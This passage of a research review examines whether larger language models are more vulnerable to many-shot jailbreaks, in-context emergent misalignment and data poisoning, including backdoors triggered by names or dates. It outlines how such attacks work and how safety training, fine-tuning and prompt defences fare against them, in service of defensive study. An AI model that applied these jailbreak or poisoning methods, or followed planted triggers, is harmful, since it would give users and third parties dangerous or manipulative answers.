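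The study's figures support a more mixed conclusion. Under the instruction used for this comparison, Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers to 45% of requests after 32 harmless exchanges and to 2% after 32 harmful ones. After 512 exchanges the order reversed, with 33% for harmless exchanges and 85% for harmful ones. With the longest prompts, Qwen2.5 7B also gave harmful answers more often when the examples were harmful. Harmful examples made the base version of Llama 3.1 8B more likely to give harmful answers and harmless examples did not, as the learning view predicts. Two processes may therefore be involved: learning from the examples, and a general weakening of safety training as the prompt grows. The argument that larger models are more vulnerable because they learn better applies only to learning from the examples.

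Experiments with much shorter prompts make it easier to separate the two. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether bad examples on one subject lead a model to misbehave on others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They showed models eight examples of an assistant giving reckless financial or sporting advice, then asked 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. They also ran a version with 35 new questions. In response to one about loneliness after a move abroad, a model that had seen the reckless advice told the user to break off contact with friends and family at home.

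On the original 64 questions, the examples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misaligned answers by about 30 percentage points compared with prompts that presented the same advice as documents to consult, where the rate stayed below 1%. Harmless advice of matching length never produced the effect, even when the prompt told the model to continue in the same style. Eight examples are also too few for length to be the cause. Here the model seems to pick up a pattern from harmful content if the prompt presents it as behaviour to continue.

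This susceptibility did not grow with model size in the one series where Liu and colleagues could check. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters all gave misaligned answers less than 3% of the time, and the largest stayed at zero with 64 and 128 examples. Rates this low are weak evidence against an effect of size, because the test could miss a trend so close to zero. Many of the longer prompts also made the openly released models refuse or produce incoherent text.

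Differences between developers were much clearer. Grok 4.1 showed the effect at rates of 11% to 13%. Kimi K2.5 showed it at 6% for examples that stated false beliefs, but hardly at all for financial advice. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, though they tested these on only 32 answers per condition, which could miss a rate of a few per cent. The leading closed models cannot be ranked by size because their developers do not publish parameter counts. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are presumably good at learning from prompts in general, and they still did not show the effect here.

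Adding examples did not always make misaligned answers more common either. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 41% of the time after two examples of reckless financial advice and 40% after eight, but only 9% after 32 and 8% after 64. It refused more often when prompts were longer, perhaps because a long run of bad advice is easier to recognise. This test used only one set of examples, so those particular examples may explain the drop, but the drop does not fit a power law in which each further example makes the bad behaviour more likely.

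## Can safety training stop models learning from harmful examples?

Safety training can counter many-shot jailbreaks by raising the intercept of the power law, which makes a harmful response less likely at the start, or by lowering the exponent, which reduces the effect of each added example. A higher intercept only forces the attacker to write a longer prompt. Anthropic tried several kinds of training in 2024, and they raised the intercept but hardly changed the exponent. A 2025 study did flatten the curve in a small Llama model, over a limited range of prompt lengths. Neither study compared the effect across model sizes. The only experiment that did used toy networks, and the larger ones were harder to retrain.

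### What training changed in Claude

Claude 2.0's safety training worked well against other attacks. On 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the most successful earlier jailbreak got harmful answers 2% of the time. But Anthropic found that a 128-shot prompt got them 31% of the time.

The researchers measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful responses at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which used ordinary conversations meant to make the model helpful and harmless. On a graph of NLL against the number of harmful examples in the prompt, training moved the lines up but did not flatten them. The model became less likely to insult or deceive when the prompt contained few examples, but adding more increased that likelihood as fast as before.

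Some of the rise in the intercept could have been an artefact of reinforcement learning, which tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few wordings. This raises the NLL of every other wording, even if the model is just as willing to give harmful answers. To check this, the researchers adjusted the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities more evenly when raised, but this cancelled only a small part of the rise.

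They then trained directly against the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote prompts with 1 to 10 examples, covering every combination of harmful and harmless questions and answers, and always ended them with a harmless response. They trained on about a billion tokens and tested on prompts with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again and the exponent was largely unaffected. Adding more harmless examples to a prompt no longer made a difference, because the model already gave harmless answers without them, but adding harmful examples had the same effect as before the training.

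Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The experiment used one of the smaller Claude 2.0 models and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples, so the model lost reward whenever the attack worked. Using these prompts for as much as half of the training mix made no qualitative difference.

K, the floor that the NLL approaches as the attacker adds examples, did not shift significantly either. A higher floor would limit the attack however long the prompt. If K were 4.6, for instance, the probability of a typical harmful response could never exceed 1%. Anthropic concludes that a lasting solution has to raise the floor or lower the exponent, and that more training of the usual kind does neither. In its article on the research, it writes that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

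Safety training might still work better than it did in these experiments. Ten examples is few compared with the hundreds used in the attack, so the model may have learned to refuse only after short runs of bad examples. A different kind of training might work, though Anthropic expects it to be hard to design without side effects.

### A higher intercept protects a faster learner less

The same increase in the intercept protects a model less when its exponent is higher. In the previous section's invented example, both models had an intercept C of 4, while the exponent α was 0.3 for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger one. Suppose the same safety training doubles both intercepts to 8. The number of shots an attacker needs is proportional to C^(1/α), so doubling C multiplies it by 2^(1/α), which is about 10 for the smaller model and 4 for the larger one.

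| Shots needed for a 50% chance of success | Smaller model (α = 0.3) | Larger model (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training (C = 4) | 350 | 34 |
| After the extra training (C = 8) | 3,500 | 135 |

A test with short prompts would not reveal the difference, because after one shot the probability of the harmful response falls from about 2% to about 0.03% in both models.

Whether the delay is long enough depends on the size of the context window. Anthropic's prompts with 205 examples were close to 70,000 tokens long, or about 340 tokens per example, so a window of a million tokens would hold about 2,900 examples. That is far more than enough to jailbreak the larger model but too few for the smaller one. To protect both equally, the developer would have to raise the larger model's intercept to about 41, ten times its original value.

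All of this depends on larger models having larger exponents. If they have the same exponent and only a lower intercept, as Anthropic's results on harmless tasks suggest, then doubling the intercept multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by the same factor at every size. A developer may also give its larger models more safety training.

Anthropic accepts that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a commercial model with a limited context window. But its researchers also found that combining the many-shot attack with another known jailbreak could make harmful responses more likely at every prompt length they tried. This lowers the intercept again and can undo some of the training's effect.

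### Safety training as a change in the odds

Why would training change a model's starting point but not how fast it learns? Arora and colleagues at Stanford University propose an answer in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They treat a language model as if it were working out which of several tasks it is supposed to be doing. For a many-shot jailbreak, the tasks might be "answer as a safe assistant" and "answer everything". The model starts with some odds between them, and each example in the prompt multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the example is under one task than under the other. For two tasks, the law amounts to

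odds after n examples = (ρₕ/ρₛ) × (pₕ/pₛ)^(kn)

Here ρₕ and ρₛ are the starting probabilities, or priors, of the harmful and safe tasks. The probability of a harmful example is pₕ under the harmful task and pₛ under the safe one. The coefficient k lets an example count for more or less than one full update, since some examples are more informative than others.

Suppose the odds of the harmful task start at 1 to 10,000 and each example doubles them. After 14 examples, the odds are 16,384 to 10,000, and the harmful task becomes the more likely one. If safety training makes the starting odds 10,000 times worse, at 1 to 100 million, the attacker needs 27 examples, only 13 more than before.

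If each example multiplied the odds by 4 in a faster learner, the attacker would need 7 examples before the extra training and 14 after it. Under both the Bayesian law and the power law, the same training adds fewer examples in a faster learner, but the proportional increases differ. The number of examples needed roughly doubles in both models under the Bayesian law, whereas in the power-law example it rose fourfold in one model and tenfold in the other.

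Under this law, a better defence would have to lower pₕ or k. As the odds of the harmful task grow, the probability of the next harmful response approaches pₕ. Training that made the model worse at the harmful task itself would lower pₕ, and so limit how often the attack could succeed. Lowering k would slow the attack at every prompt length. If training only changes the priors, a long enough prompt will always overcome it. Anthropic cites a similar theoretical result from 2023 by Wolf and colleagues, that if models do reason in this way, then for any behaviour they are capable of, some prompt can bring it out.

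### Did larger models need more training?

To find out which of these quantities training changes, Arora and colleagues built small networks whose tasks they knew exactly. The training text came from five artificial sources, each a random process that produced symbols in its own pattern. Each prompt contained samples from one source, and the network had to continue the pattern. The networks had seven different depths, from 1 to 16 layers, and between 8 and 114 million parameters. Only networks at the five depths of three or more layers learned from their prompts.

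The researchers then fine-tuned each network on text from one source, as a developer might train a model towards safe behaviour, and tested whether prompts could bring back the other four. A little fine-tuning barely changed the priors. Beyond a threshold, which was higher for larger networks, the priors shifted abruptly to the fine-tuning source. What the networks had learned about the sources themselves changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size.

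Larger networks needed more fine-tuning here, although on the learning view they should have needed less, because they would learn more from good examples too. A developer who scaled up a model without scaling up its safety training might then end up with less protection, even if the larger model learned no faster from prompts.

However, the result is a weak guide to commercial models. The networks that learned from prompts ranged only from 22 to 114 million parameters and differed only in depth, and the "unwanted" behaviour was a pattern of meaningless symbols. The comparison also depends on how the networks were pretrained. In one version of the experiment, all sizes trained for the same number of steps, which left the smaller ones undertrained and exaggerated the effect of size. The main version gave every size the same amount of computation. This is fairer, but it meant that the three-layer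 network went through its training text 27 times and the 16-layer one only 5 times, which could account for some of the remaining difference.

The type of training mattered too. The researchers repeated the experiment with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. This changed the networks' knowledge of the sources as well as the priors. But the change was not selective, because it also worsened the networks' performance on the source they were supposed to favour.

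### Does the law hold for real models?

Arora and colleagues also tested seven released models trained to follow instructions. Four were Llama models, with 1, 3, 8 and 405 billion parameters, and three were Gemma models with 2 or 7 billion. The prompts contained examples from two reasoning tests, three tests of personality traits such as narcissism, and a set of harmful requests from HarmBench.

The Bayesian law described the results about as well as the power law. Across all models and tests, its typical error was 16.3% of the average probability it was meant to predict, compared with 16.8% for the power law. Two other formulas had errors of 16.0% and 16.4%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

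The Bayesian law was better at predicting results on long prompts from results on short ones, which is what a developer would want it for. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve from the synthetic experiments, the Bayesian law's error on the rest was 4.9% and the power law's was 6.2%. But when they used the first 10%, the power law did better on the three largest networks. The researchers do not claim that language models are Bayesian learners, because formulas that make no assumption about Bayesian reasoning fit equally well.

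All the formulas fitted much less well on harmful requests, which matter most here. The Bayesian law's error was never above 11% on the personality tests, but on harmful requests it ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for one of the small Gemma models, and was 35% for Llama 3.1 405B. Forecasts of how many examples a jailbreak will need are therefore unreliable, even when the general shape of the curve is right. The study also does not tabulate how quickly each of the seven models learned, so despite their wide range of sizes, it does not establish whether the larger ones learned faster from harmful examples.

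To study safety training in a real model, the researchers compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The fitted priors for harmful behaviour were lower in the trained version, but with enough examples the harmful task still became more likely. The researchers conclude that Meta's training changed the starting odds but didn't change how well the model could learn the behaviour from a prompt.

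Their figures for harmful requests fit this conclusion less well. The fitted value of pₕ, the ceiling that the attack approaches, was 85% for the base version and 39% for the trained one. On this test, Meta's training seems to have lowered the ceiling as well as the starting odds. A 39% ceiling is still a weak defence, because an attacker can try several times, but it does more than delay the attack.

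The coefficient k was higher in the trained version for harmful requests (0.035, against 0.015) and lower on all three personality tests. The speed of learning also depends on the likelihood ratio, so k alone doesn't show which version learned faster.

The test of harmful requests was also narrow. It measured the probability of a single fixed phrase that opened every compliant answer, including all the examples in the prompt. A model could learn to copy the phrase without becoming equally likely to supply the harmful content that would follow.

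### A fine-tuning method that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery reported in 2025 that fine-tuning can reduce the exponent after all. They tested two defences, separately and together, on the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B.

One defence strips the chat model's special markers out of the user's text. These markers separate the model's turns from the user's, so an attacker who can't insert them has to use made-up labels in the invented conversation. The other defence fine-tunes the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot jailbreaks of 8 to 65 shots that ended with a refusal or a polite answer, and half of these used made-up labels. The rest were normal conversations, plus a few number sequences to continue, included to preserve ordinary in-context learning.

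The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo to judge the model's answers for three sets of harmful requests and one set of insults. The table gives the share of answers judged inappropriate, with both figures where the two judges disagreed. Each prompt contained 48 examples, or 28 for the third set.

| Test | No defence | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
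| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Fine-tuning also changed the slope of the NLL. For insults, it rose from −0.013 to +0.001, so extra examples no longer made an insult more likely. The slopes for the second and third sets of harmful requests also became slightly positive. The slope for the first set became flatter but stayed negative, at −0.011.

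Fine-tuning made the model only slightly less useful. It did not affect the model's ability to learn a new task, labelling the digits of a sequence as odd or even, from up to 64 examples. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before, and it scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard test of conversation, against 7.85 for the original, a difference within the margin of error. But when the judges compared answers from ordinary conversations side by side, they preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%. The researchers attributed this to a change in style that a broader training set might prevent.

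This is evidence against the worry that a developer can't suppress harmful in-context learning without also suppressing the useful kind. Another part of the study provides some evidence for it. The researchers also tried adjusting the model's internal activity directly, to help it distinguish the user's text from its own. Every adjustment was either too weak to stop the jailbreak or so strong that it also disrupted normal learning from the prompt.

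Fine-tuning flattened the curve here but not at Anthropic, a difference Ackerman and Panickssery credit to the made-up labels in their training set. Without those labels, the model did not generalise beyond the cases it had seen. Prompt length is another plausible reason. Anthropic trained on at most 10 examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts at least as long as those they tested. They therefore did not find out whether the protection extends to attacks longer than those in training.

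Their own projection suggests that safety training may not be enough. On the first set of harmful requests, where the slope stayed negative, they estimate that jailbreaks would begin to work again at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They suggest that fine-tuning on longer attacks might push this point back further, but they did not try it. By their figures, 32,000 tokens is four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on prompts of about 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could reach the projected point of failure.

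It is also unclear whether the defences would work as well on larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that stripping the markers worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model is too weak to make sense of unfamiliar labels. A more capable model might cope with them. Anthropic's results support this. When its researchers changed the labels in prompts for Claude 2.0, the intercept moved but the exponent did not, and if anything the attack became slightly more effective. They also found that a model's internal representation of new labels comes to resemble that of the real ones over the course of a prompt. Stripping the markers may therefore become less effective as models get larger, in which case they would depend more on fine-tuning.

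### Changing the prompt instead of the model

A developer that runs its own service can also alter or block a prompt before the model processes it. Anthropic tested two such defences on Claude 2.0 against a 205-shot attack that succeeded 61% of the time without them. Adding 20 examples of refused requests before the attack reduced the success rate only to 54%, while adding a written warning before and after the attack reduced it to 2%.

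If the attack works through in-context learning, the refusals would be expected to have a weak effect, since the prompt contained only 20 good examples and 205 bad ones. A developer could add more refusals, but the researchers consider it impractical for a defence to grow with the attack. The warning doesn't need to grow, and it remained effective at every attack length they tested. They did not measure how often it made the model refuse legitimate requests, or whether it made long prompts less useful. The 2% figure therefore shows that a warning can stop the attack, but not that a company could add one to every conversation without causing these problems.

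An example refusal may be more effective when it comes after the user's request. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes adding a single fixed example of a refused request there, and reports that this substantially reduced the success of many-shot and related attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with little loss of usefulness.

The proposal is based on how the two open models' internal activity changed when researchers put different numbers of harmful examples before the same harmful request. After one example, the activity resembled the pattern typical of harmful requests. It shifted steadily as they added more, and after 16 it resembled the pattern for harmless requests. On this account, the attack works because the model stops representing the request as harmful, and a refusal shifts the activity back toward the harmful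 pattern.

This explanation has a gap, because these models process text from left to right, so an example placed after the request can't change how the model represented the request. It can only affect the answer that follows. The defence may work simply because the refusal is the most recent thing in the prompt. The claim that one refusal can outweigh any number of harmful examples also needs testing with many more than the 16 examples the researchers used to track this drift.

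### How newer models fare

Anthropic said in April 2024 that it had introduced some defences, and that classifying and modifying prompts had worked better than fine-tuning. It was still studying how much these methods reduced the usefulness of its models, including Claude 3. Attack success rates measured on a commercial service may therefore reflect such defences as much as the model's own training. Openly released models don't have this protection unless whoever runs them adds it.

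Many-shot jailbreaks still worked on some models a year and a half later. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) used them as a baseline for another attack and reported that they succeeded between 12.5% and 50% of the time on four models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the more recent GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not pick up bad behaviour from eight examples. But Claude 2.0 also gave almost no harmful answers after eight examples, and it gave many after 205. Anthropic's results would lead one to expect any well-trained model to resist short prompts, so this resistance does not show that the exponent has fallen.

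None of these tests of newer models checks whether safety training protects larger and smaller versions from the same developer equally well. Published success rates for closed models could not fully answer that question while developers keep parameter counts secret. An outside researcher could test it on open models by applying Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning to Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B, then trying prompts several times longer than those in the training set. Larger models' faster learning would be much less of a worry if the exponent fell by a similar proportion at every size, but a fall in only the smallest model would give the learning view its strongest support so far.

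## Do larger models learn more from the same poisoned fine-tuning examples?

In the broadest experiment on this question, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 openly released models on identical poisoned datasets, and larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour on average. The trend was clear for data that trained models to answer harmful requests, weaker for data that trained a political slant, and uncertain for data that planted a backdoor. One of the eight model series showed the opposite trend. An earlier study of three models found that the effect of size depended on the attack. Later work on much larger models tested a related but different question.

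### Two attacks on three sizes of one model

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, compared versions of Tk-Instruct, an instruction-following model, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each version on roughly 5,000 examples, about 500 from each of ten tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or a comment abusive. They poisoned 100 of the examples to teach the model to treat any text containing a certain name as positive, making the name the trigger for a backdoor. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks not used in training and counted how often each model classified the texts as positive.

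In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, an extended version of their conference paper, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found that the smallest model made this mistake 40% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter model nearly every time. The 11-billion-parameter model did no worse than the 3-billion one, but both were so close to 100% that the test could not show a difference between them. The informative comparison is therefore between the smallest model and the 3-billion one.

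In the same attack, larger models also reached a given error rate after fewer passes through the data. In a subtler version with only correctly labelled poisoned examples, the smallest model mislabelled 24.8% of the test texts, while what appears to be the 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 55.6%.

Wan and colleagues then tried to ruin the model's output on any task whenever the trigger appeared. The training data now covered 756 tasks, some of which they poisoned. On tasks outside the training data, inserting the trigger lowered the smallest model's scores by 36.9 points on average and the largest model's by 25.0. An unpoisoned model lost about 8 points, because changing a name in a text can make the expected answer wrong. The largest model was the least affected, and according to Bowen and colleagues the other two models were about equally vulnerable.

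Wan and colleagues do not explain why the trend reversed. The first attack teaches a simple association between a name and a favourable verdict, and they suggest that larger models are better at carrying poisoned information from one task to another. The second attack has to override the model's ability to translate, summarise or answer questions, which may be harder in a larger model. The reversal could also be chance. When the researchers poisoned 18 tasks, the drop in scores varied from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs, a much larger difference than the 12 points between the smallest and largest models. With 36 tasks, the drop varied only from 42.9 to 46.0 points. Bowen and colleagues object that the size comparisons have no error bars.

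Training settings mattered as much as size in the first attack. With the usual ten epochs, or passes through the data, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 92.8% of the test texts. Stopping after two epochs reduced this to 21.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 4.5 points. Training for ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate reduced it to 29.9% but lowered accuracy by 8 points. Both mislabelling rates are below the 40% for the smallest model with full training.

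### A larger experiment with identical data

Bowen and colleagues wanted to test more models and use a statistical test. They chose eight model series that already had safety training from their developers: Google's Gemma and Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2, and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. The models have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The conference paper reports 24 models and the extended version reports 23.

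Each dataset contained 5,000 examples, and the poisoning rate was 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%. In the poisoned versions, the attacker or careless curator therefore contributed between 25 and 100 examples. All models trained for five epochs with the same settings. The researchers built three datasets:

- **Harmful answers.** The poison consisted of helpful responses to harmful requests, mixed with harmless passages from books. This represents a customer who wants to strip a model of its safety training. After fine-tuning, the model answered 50 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test, and an OpenAI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how specific, convincing and willing it was.
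- **Political slant.** The same book passages accompanied hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, which Claude 3 had written in the style of a Fox News personality. Here nobody intends any harm, and the slant comes from poor curation. The researchers kept back 50 questions for testing, and scored the answers from −1 (strongly favourable to Biden) to 1 (strongly unfavourable).
- **Date-triggered insecure code.** The model learned to write safe code when the prompt gave one year and code with a security flaw when it gave the next. This is a backdoor of the kind an attacker might plant by publishing text online. The score ran from −1 for good, safe code to 1 for good code with the flaw, with useless code at 0.

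The main measure is the "learned overall score", the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it. A model that scored 0.10 on harmful answers before fine-tuning and 0.45 afterwards would have a learned overall score of 0.35. Without the subtraction, a model that already answered harmful requests would seem to have learned to do so from the poisoned examples.

The subtraction does not remove the effect of the clean examples. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken a model's safety training, and if this happens more in larger models, it would add to the trend for harmful answers even without the poison. Comparing each model with a copy fine-tuned on the unpoisoned version of the dataset would have controlled for this. The problem affects the political results less, since passages from books are unlikely to make a model hostile towards Biden.

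### How much difference size made

To estimate the effect of size, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

learned overall score = a + c + β × log N

where N is the number of parameters, a is a constant for the model's series and c is a constant for the poisoning rate. Because every series has its own constant, a difference between, say, Llama and Qwen models in general does not affect β. The estimate comes from comparing larger and smaller models within the same series. A positive β means that models are more vulnerable with scale.

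The table gives the estimates of β, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if size had no effect. The last column converts the result after five epochs into the expected difference between models with 2 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Dataset | β after 1 epoch | β after 5 epochs | Range of the score | Difference, 2 to 70 billion |
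|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.063 (0.001) | 0 to 1 | 0.22 |
| Political slant | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.040 (0.022) | −1 to 1 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.024 (0.129) | −1 to 1 | 0.09 |

The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm, which neither version of the paper specifies. With natural logarithms, going from 2 to 70 billion parameters raises log N by 3.56, so the difference is 0.063 × 3.56, or 0.22. With base-10 logarithms, log N rises by 1.54 and the difference is only 0.10. The figure of 0.22 is very probably right, because the size axis of the main graph in the conference version has marks at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72.0 billion, each about 2.7 times the one before, as expected with natural logarithms.

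The average difference of 0.22 for harmful answers is more than a fifth of the whole scale, though the published standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.08 to 0.36. Doubling the number of parameters adds only about 0.04. The differences for slant and insecure code are 7% and 4% of the full range, which is smaller than they look in the table because those scales are twice as wide.

Bowen and colleagues describe the larger models as learning harmful behaviour more quickly. However, β grew over several passes through the same examples. If speed were the only difference, the smaller models should have started to catch up and β should have shrunk. For harmful answers, β rose from 0.037 after one epoch to 0.062 after two and then stayed at about that level. For political slant, it rose throughout. The smaller models might still have caught up with more training, because the learning rate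 fell steadily to zero over the five epochs and every model learned less in the later ones.

The harmful-answer score also rewards detail and persuasiveness, which a more capable model may supply whether or not it learned more from the poison.

The backdoor result is the least secure of the three, and later writers have sometimes overstated it. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) says that a 72-billion-parameter model learns hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. Bowen and colleagues' experiment does not establish this (p = 0.129), and they call the evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

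Their results for OpenAI's models were similarly uneven. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score for political slant after five epochs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also became markedly biased. But only GPT-4o mini learned the insecure-code backdoor to a moderate degree, at the 2% poisoning rate. GPT-4o mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, so this one result goes against the idea that larger models learn backdoors more easily.

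### What eight series can establish

The models in a series share much of their training data and methods, so their results are not independent. If one developer's safety training is fragile, for example, all of its models may be easier to poison. Twenty-four models may therefore provide little more information than eight.

Statisticians deal with this by clustering, which means allowing the errors within a group to be related and judging the uncertainty of the estimate from the differences between groups. In both versions of the paper, the text describes the errors as clustered by model, but the table caption describes them as clustered by model series. Both methods account for each model appearing several times, at different poisoning rates, but only clustering by series accounts for what the models in a series have in common.

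If the caption is right, the researchers used the more suitable method, but with only eight groups. A standard error calculated from so few groups is a rough estimate, since one unusual series can change it a great deal. The published p-values match a normal distribution, which treats the standard error as exactly known. A more cautious calculation would use a t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of groups. The p-value for harmful answers would then rise from 0.001 to between 0.01 and 0.02, which is still good evidence of a trend. The p-value for political slant would rise from 0.022 to just over the usual threshold of 0.05, and the one for insecure code from 0.129 to about 0.17.

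Even eight may be too high a count, because Meta released three of the series, Google two and Alibaba two, and successive generations from the same company probably share methods.

### The exception of Gemma 2

In the Gemma 2 series, the larger models seemed less vulnerable than the smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues had to check whether this was real before trying to explain it, because they singled out Gemma 2 only after seeing that it had the lowest slope. The lowest of eight noisy estimates will usually be below its true value, so taking it at face value would exaggerate how much Gemma 2 differs from the other series.

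They corrected for this by assuming that the true slopes of the eight series are themselves spread around some average, and pulling each estimate towards that average. In simplified form,

corrected slope = w × (estimated slope) + (1 − w) × (average slope)

where w is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the estimate is noisier. Suppose that a series has an estimated slope of −0.12, the average is 0.06, and the noise is as large as the real differences between series, which makes w equal to 0.5. The corrected slope is −0.03. The series still looks like an exception, but a much milder one.

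After this correction, Gemma 2's slope for harmful answers after five epochs was −0.063, as steep as the overall trend but in the opposite direction. The probability that the true slope is negative was 96%. For political slant, the corrected slope was −0.141 and the probability was above 99.9%. For insecure code, the slope was −0.011 and the probability was only 64%. Bowen and colleagues also used a correction that does not assume a spread of true slopes, and it gave largely similar results. Its 95% ranges were entirely below zero for harmful answers (−0.207 to −0.035) and political slant (−0.224 to −0.058), but not for insecure code (−0.106 to 0.050).

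So the exception is probably real for two of the three datasets, but its cause is unknown. Bowen and colleagues mention distillation only in the extended version of the paper. Their suggestion that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually vulnerable has some support, since this 2-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than others of similar size. In a series with only a few models, one such model at the small end is enough to change the slope of the trend line. If that explains the exception, Google has not found a way to make large models resistant, and developers would learn more from studying what made the small one vulnerable.

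If distillation causes the weakness, then of two otherwise identical small models, only the one trained with distillation should show it. If Google's larger models are instead unusually resistant, they should learn less from the poisoned examples than other companies' models of the same size.

Leaving out Gemma 2 strengthens the main result. The trend becomes statistically significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except the first epoch for insecure code, where it is marginal. But removing the lowest of eight slopes always raises the average of the rest, even if the slopes differ only by chance. The researchers corrected for this selection effect when they estimated Gemma 2's slope, but they report no such correction for the results without it. Readers who think Gemma 2 is a one-off that other developers won't repeat have a reason to leave it out. That reason doesn't apply if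 the question is whether size makes models vulnerable regardless of how developers train them, because Gemma 2 is the best evidence in the experiment that size might not.

### Does the trend hold with less poison?

An attacker who publishes poisoned text online might control a far smaller share of the training data than the 0.5% to 2% in these experiments. If size mattered only at high poisoning rates, the trend would be less of a concern. Bowen and colleagues explored this by adding the poisoning rate p to the equation and allowing it to alter the effect of size:

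learned overall score = a + β₁ log N + β₂ log p + β₃ (log N × log p)

The effect of size at poisoning rate p is now β₁ + β₃ log p. As p falls, this effect shrinks if β₃ is positive and grows if β₃ is negative.

After one epoch, β₃ was positive for harmful answers (0.074) and political slant (0.048), so size mattered less at low poisoning rates. After five epochs, β₃ was close to zero for harmful answers (0.003) and negative for political slant (−0.064, p = 0.024). Size then affected slant more with 25 poisoned examples than with 100. The difference was about 0.09 per unit of log N, more than twice the average effect in the earlier table. For insecure code, β₃ never differed significantly from zero.

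The reversal may occur because differences between models are easiest to see when the poisoning is moderate. After a single pass over 25 bad examples, few models of any size may have learned much. After five passes over 100, many may have picked up about as much slant as the test can measure, leaving larger models little room to score higher. The nearly maximal slant scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it.

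They conclude that the trend may not depend on the poisoning rate, but warn against reading too much into this. The rates tested cover only a fourfold range, and the share of training data that an attacker could poison through the web could be hundreds of times smaller than the lowest rate tested. The dataset also always had 5,000 examples, so the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate changed together, and the experiment cannot show which of them matters. Souly and colleagues, however, report that the number matters more in fine-tuning, as it does in pretraining.

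### Full fine-tuning and stronger attackers

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This takes less computation than full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters. They consider it unlikely that full fine-tuning would give substantially different results, because LoRA often performs about as well and keeps the proportion of trainable parameters roughly the same across models.

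With the LoRA setting used in the study, the proportion of trainable parameters falls as models grow. Much of a language model consists of square tables of d × d parameters, where d is the width of the model. For each such table, LoRA adds two narrow ones with 2 × d × r parameters in total, where r is the rank, a number the researcher chooses. The study used a rank of 16, so the additions amount to 32/d of the original table. This is 1.6% for a width of 2,048, typical of a small model, and 0.4% for a width of 8,192, typical of a model with 70 billion parameters. The larger models therefore had proportionally less room to change. If this mattered at all with so few poisoned examples, it probably made the trend look weaker than it would have with full fine-tuning.

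In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested full fine-tuning as well as LoRA on 21 openly released models with up to 8 billion parameters. They assumed a much stronger attacker, who has a copy of the model and can train it entirely on harmful data or directly interfere with its internal activity. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials to find the most damaging settings, discarding any that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. Every model, regardless of size, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one of the attacks.

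Being small gives a model no real protection against an attacker like this. The result is compatible with the trend that Bowen and colleagues found, because size could still affect how much a model learns from a few dozen bad examples when nobody has tuned the settings to do the most damage. Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with versions that their developers had trained further. The further training seemed to affect how easily attackers could undo a model's refusals, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. This makes any simple rule about size harder to support, since two developers' safety training may respond differently to tampering.

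### Much larger models and a different kind of harm

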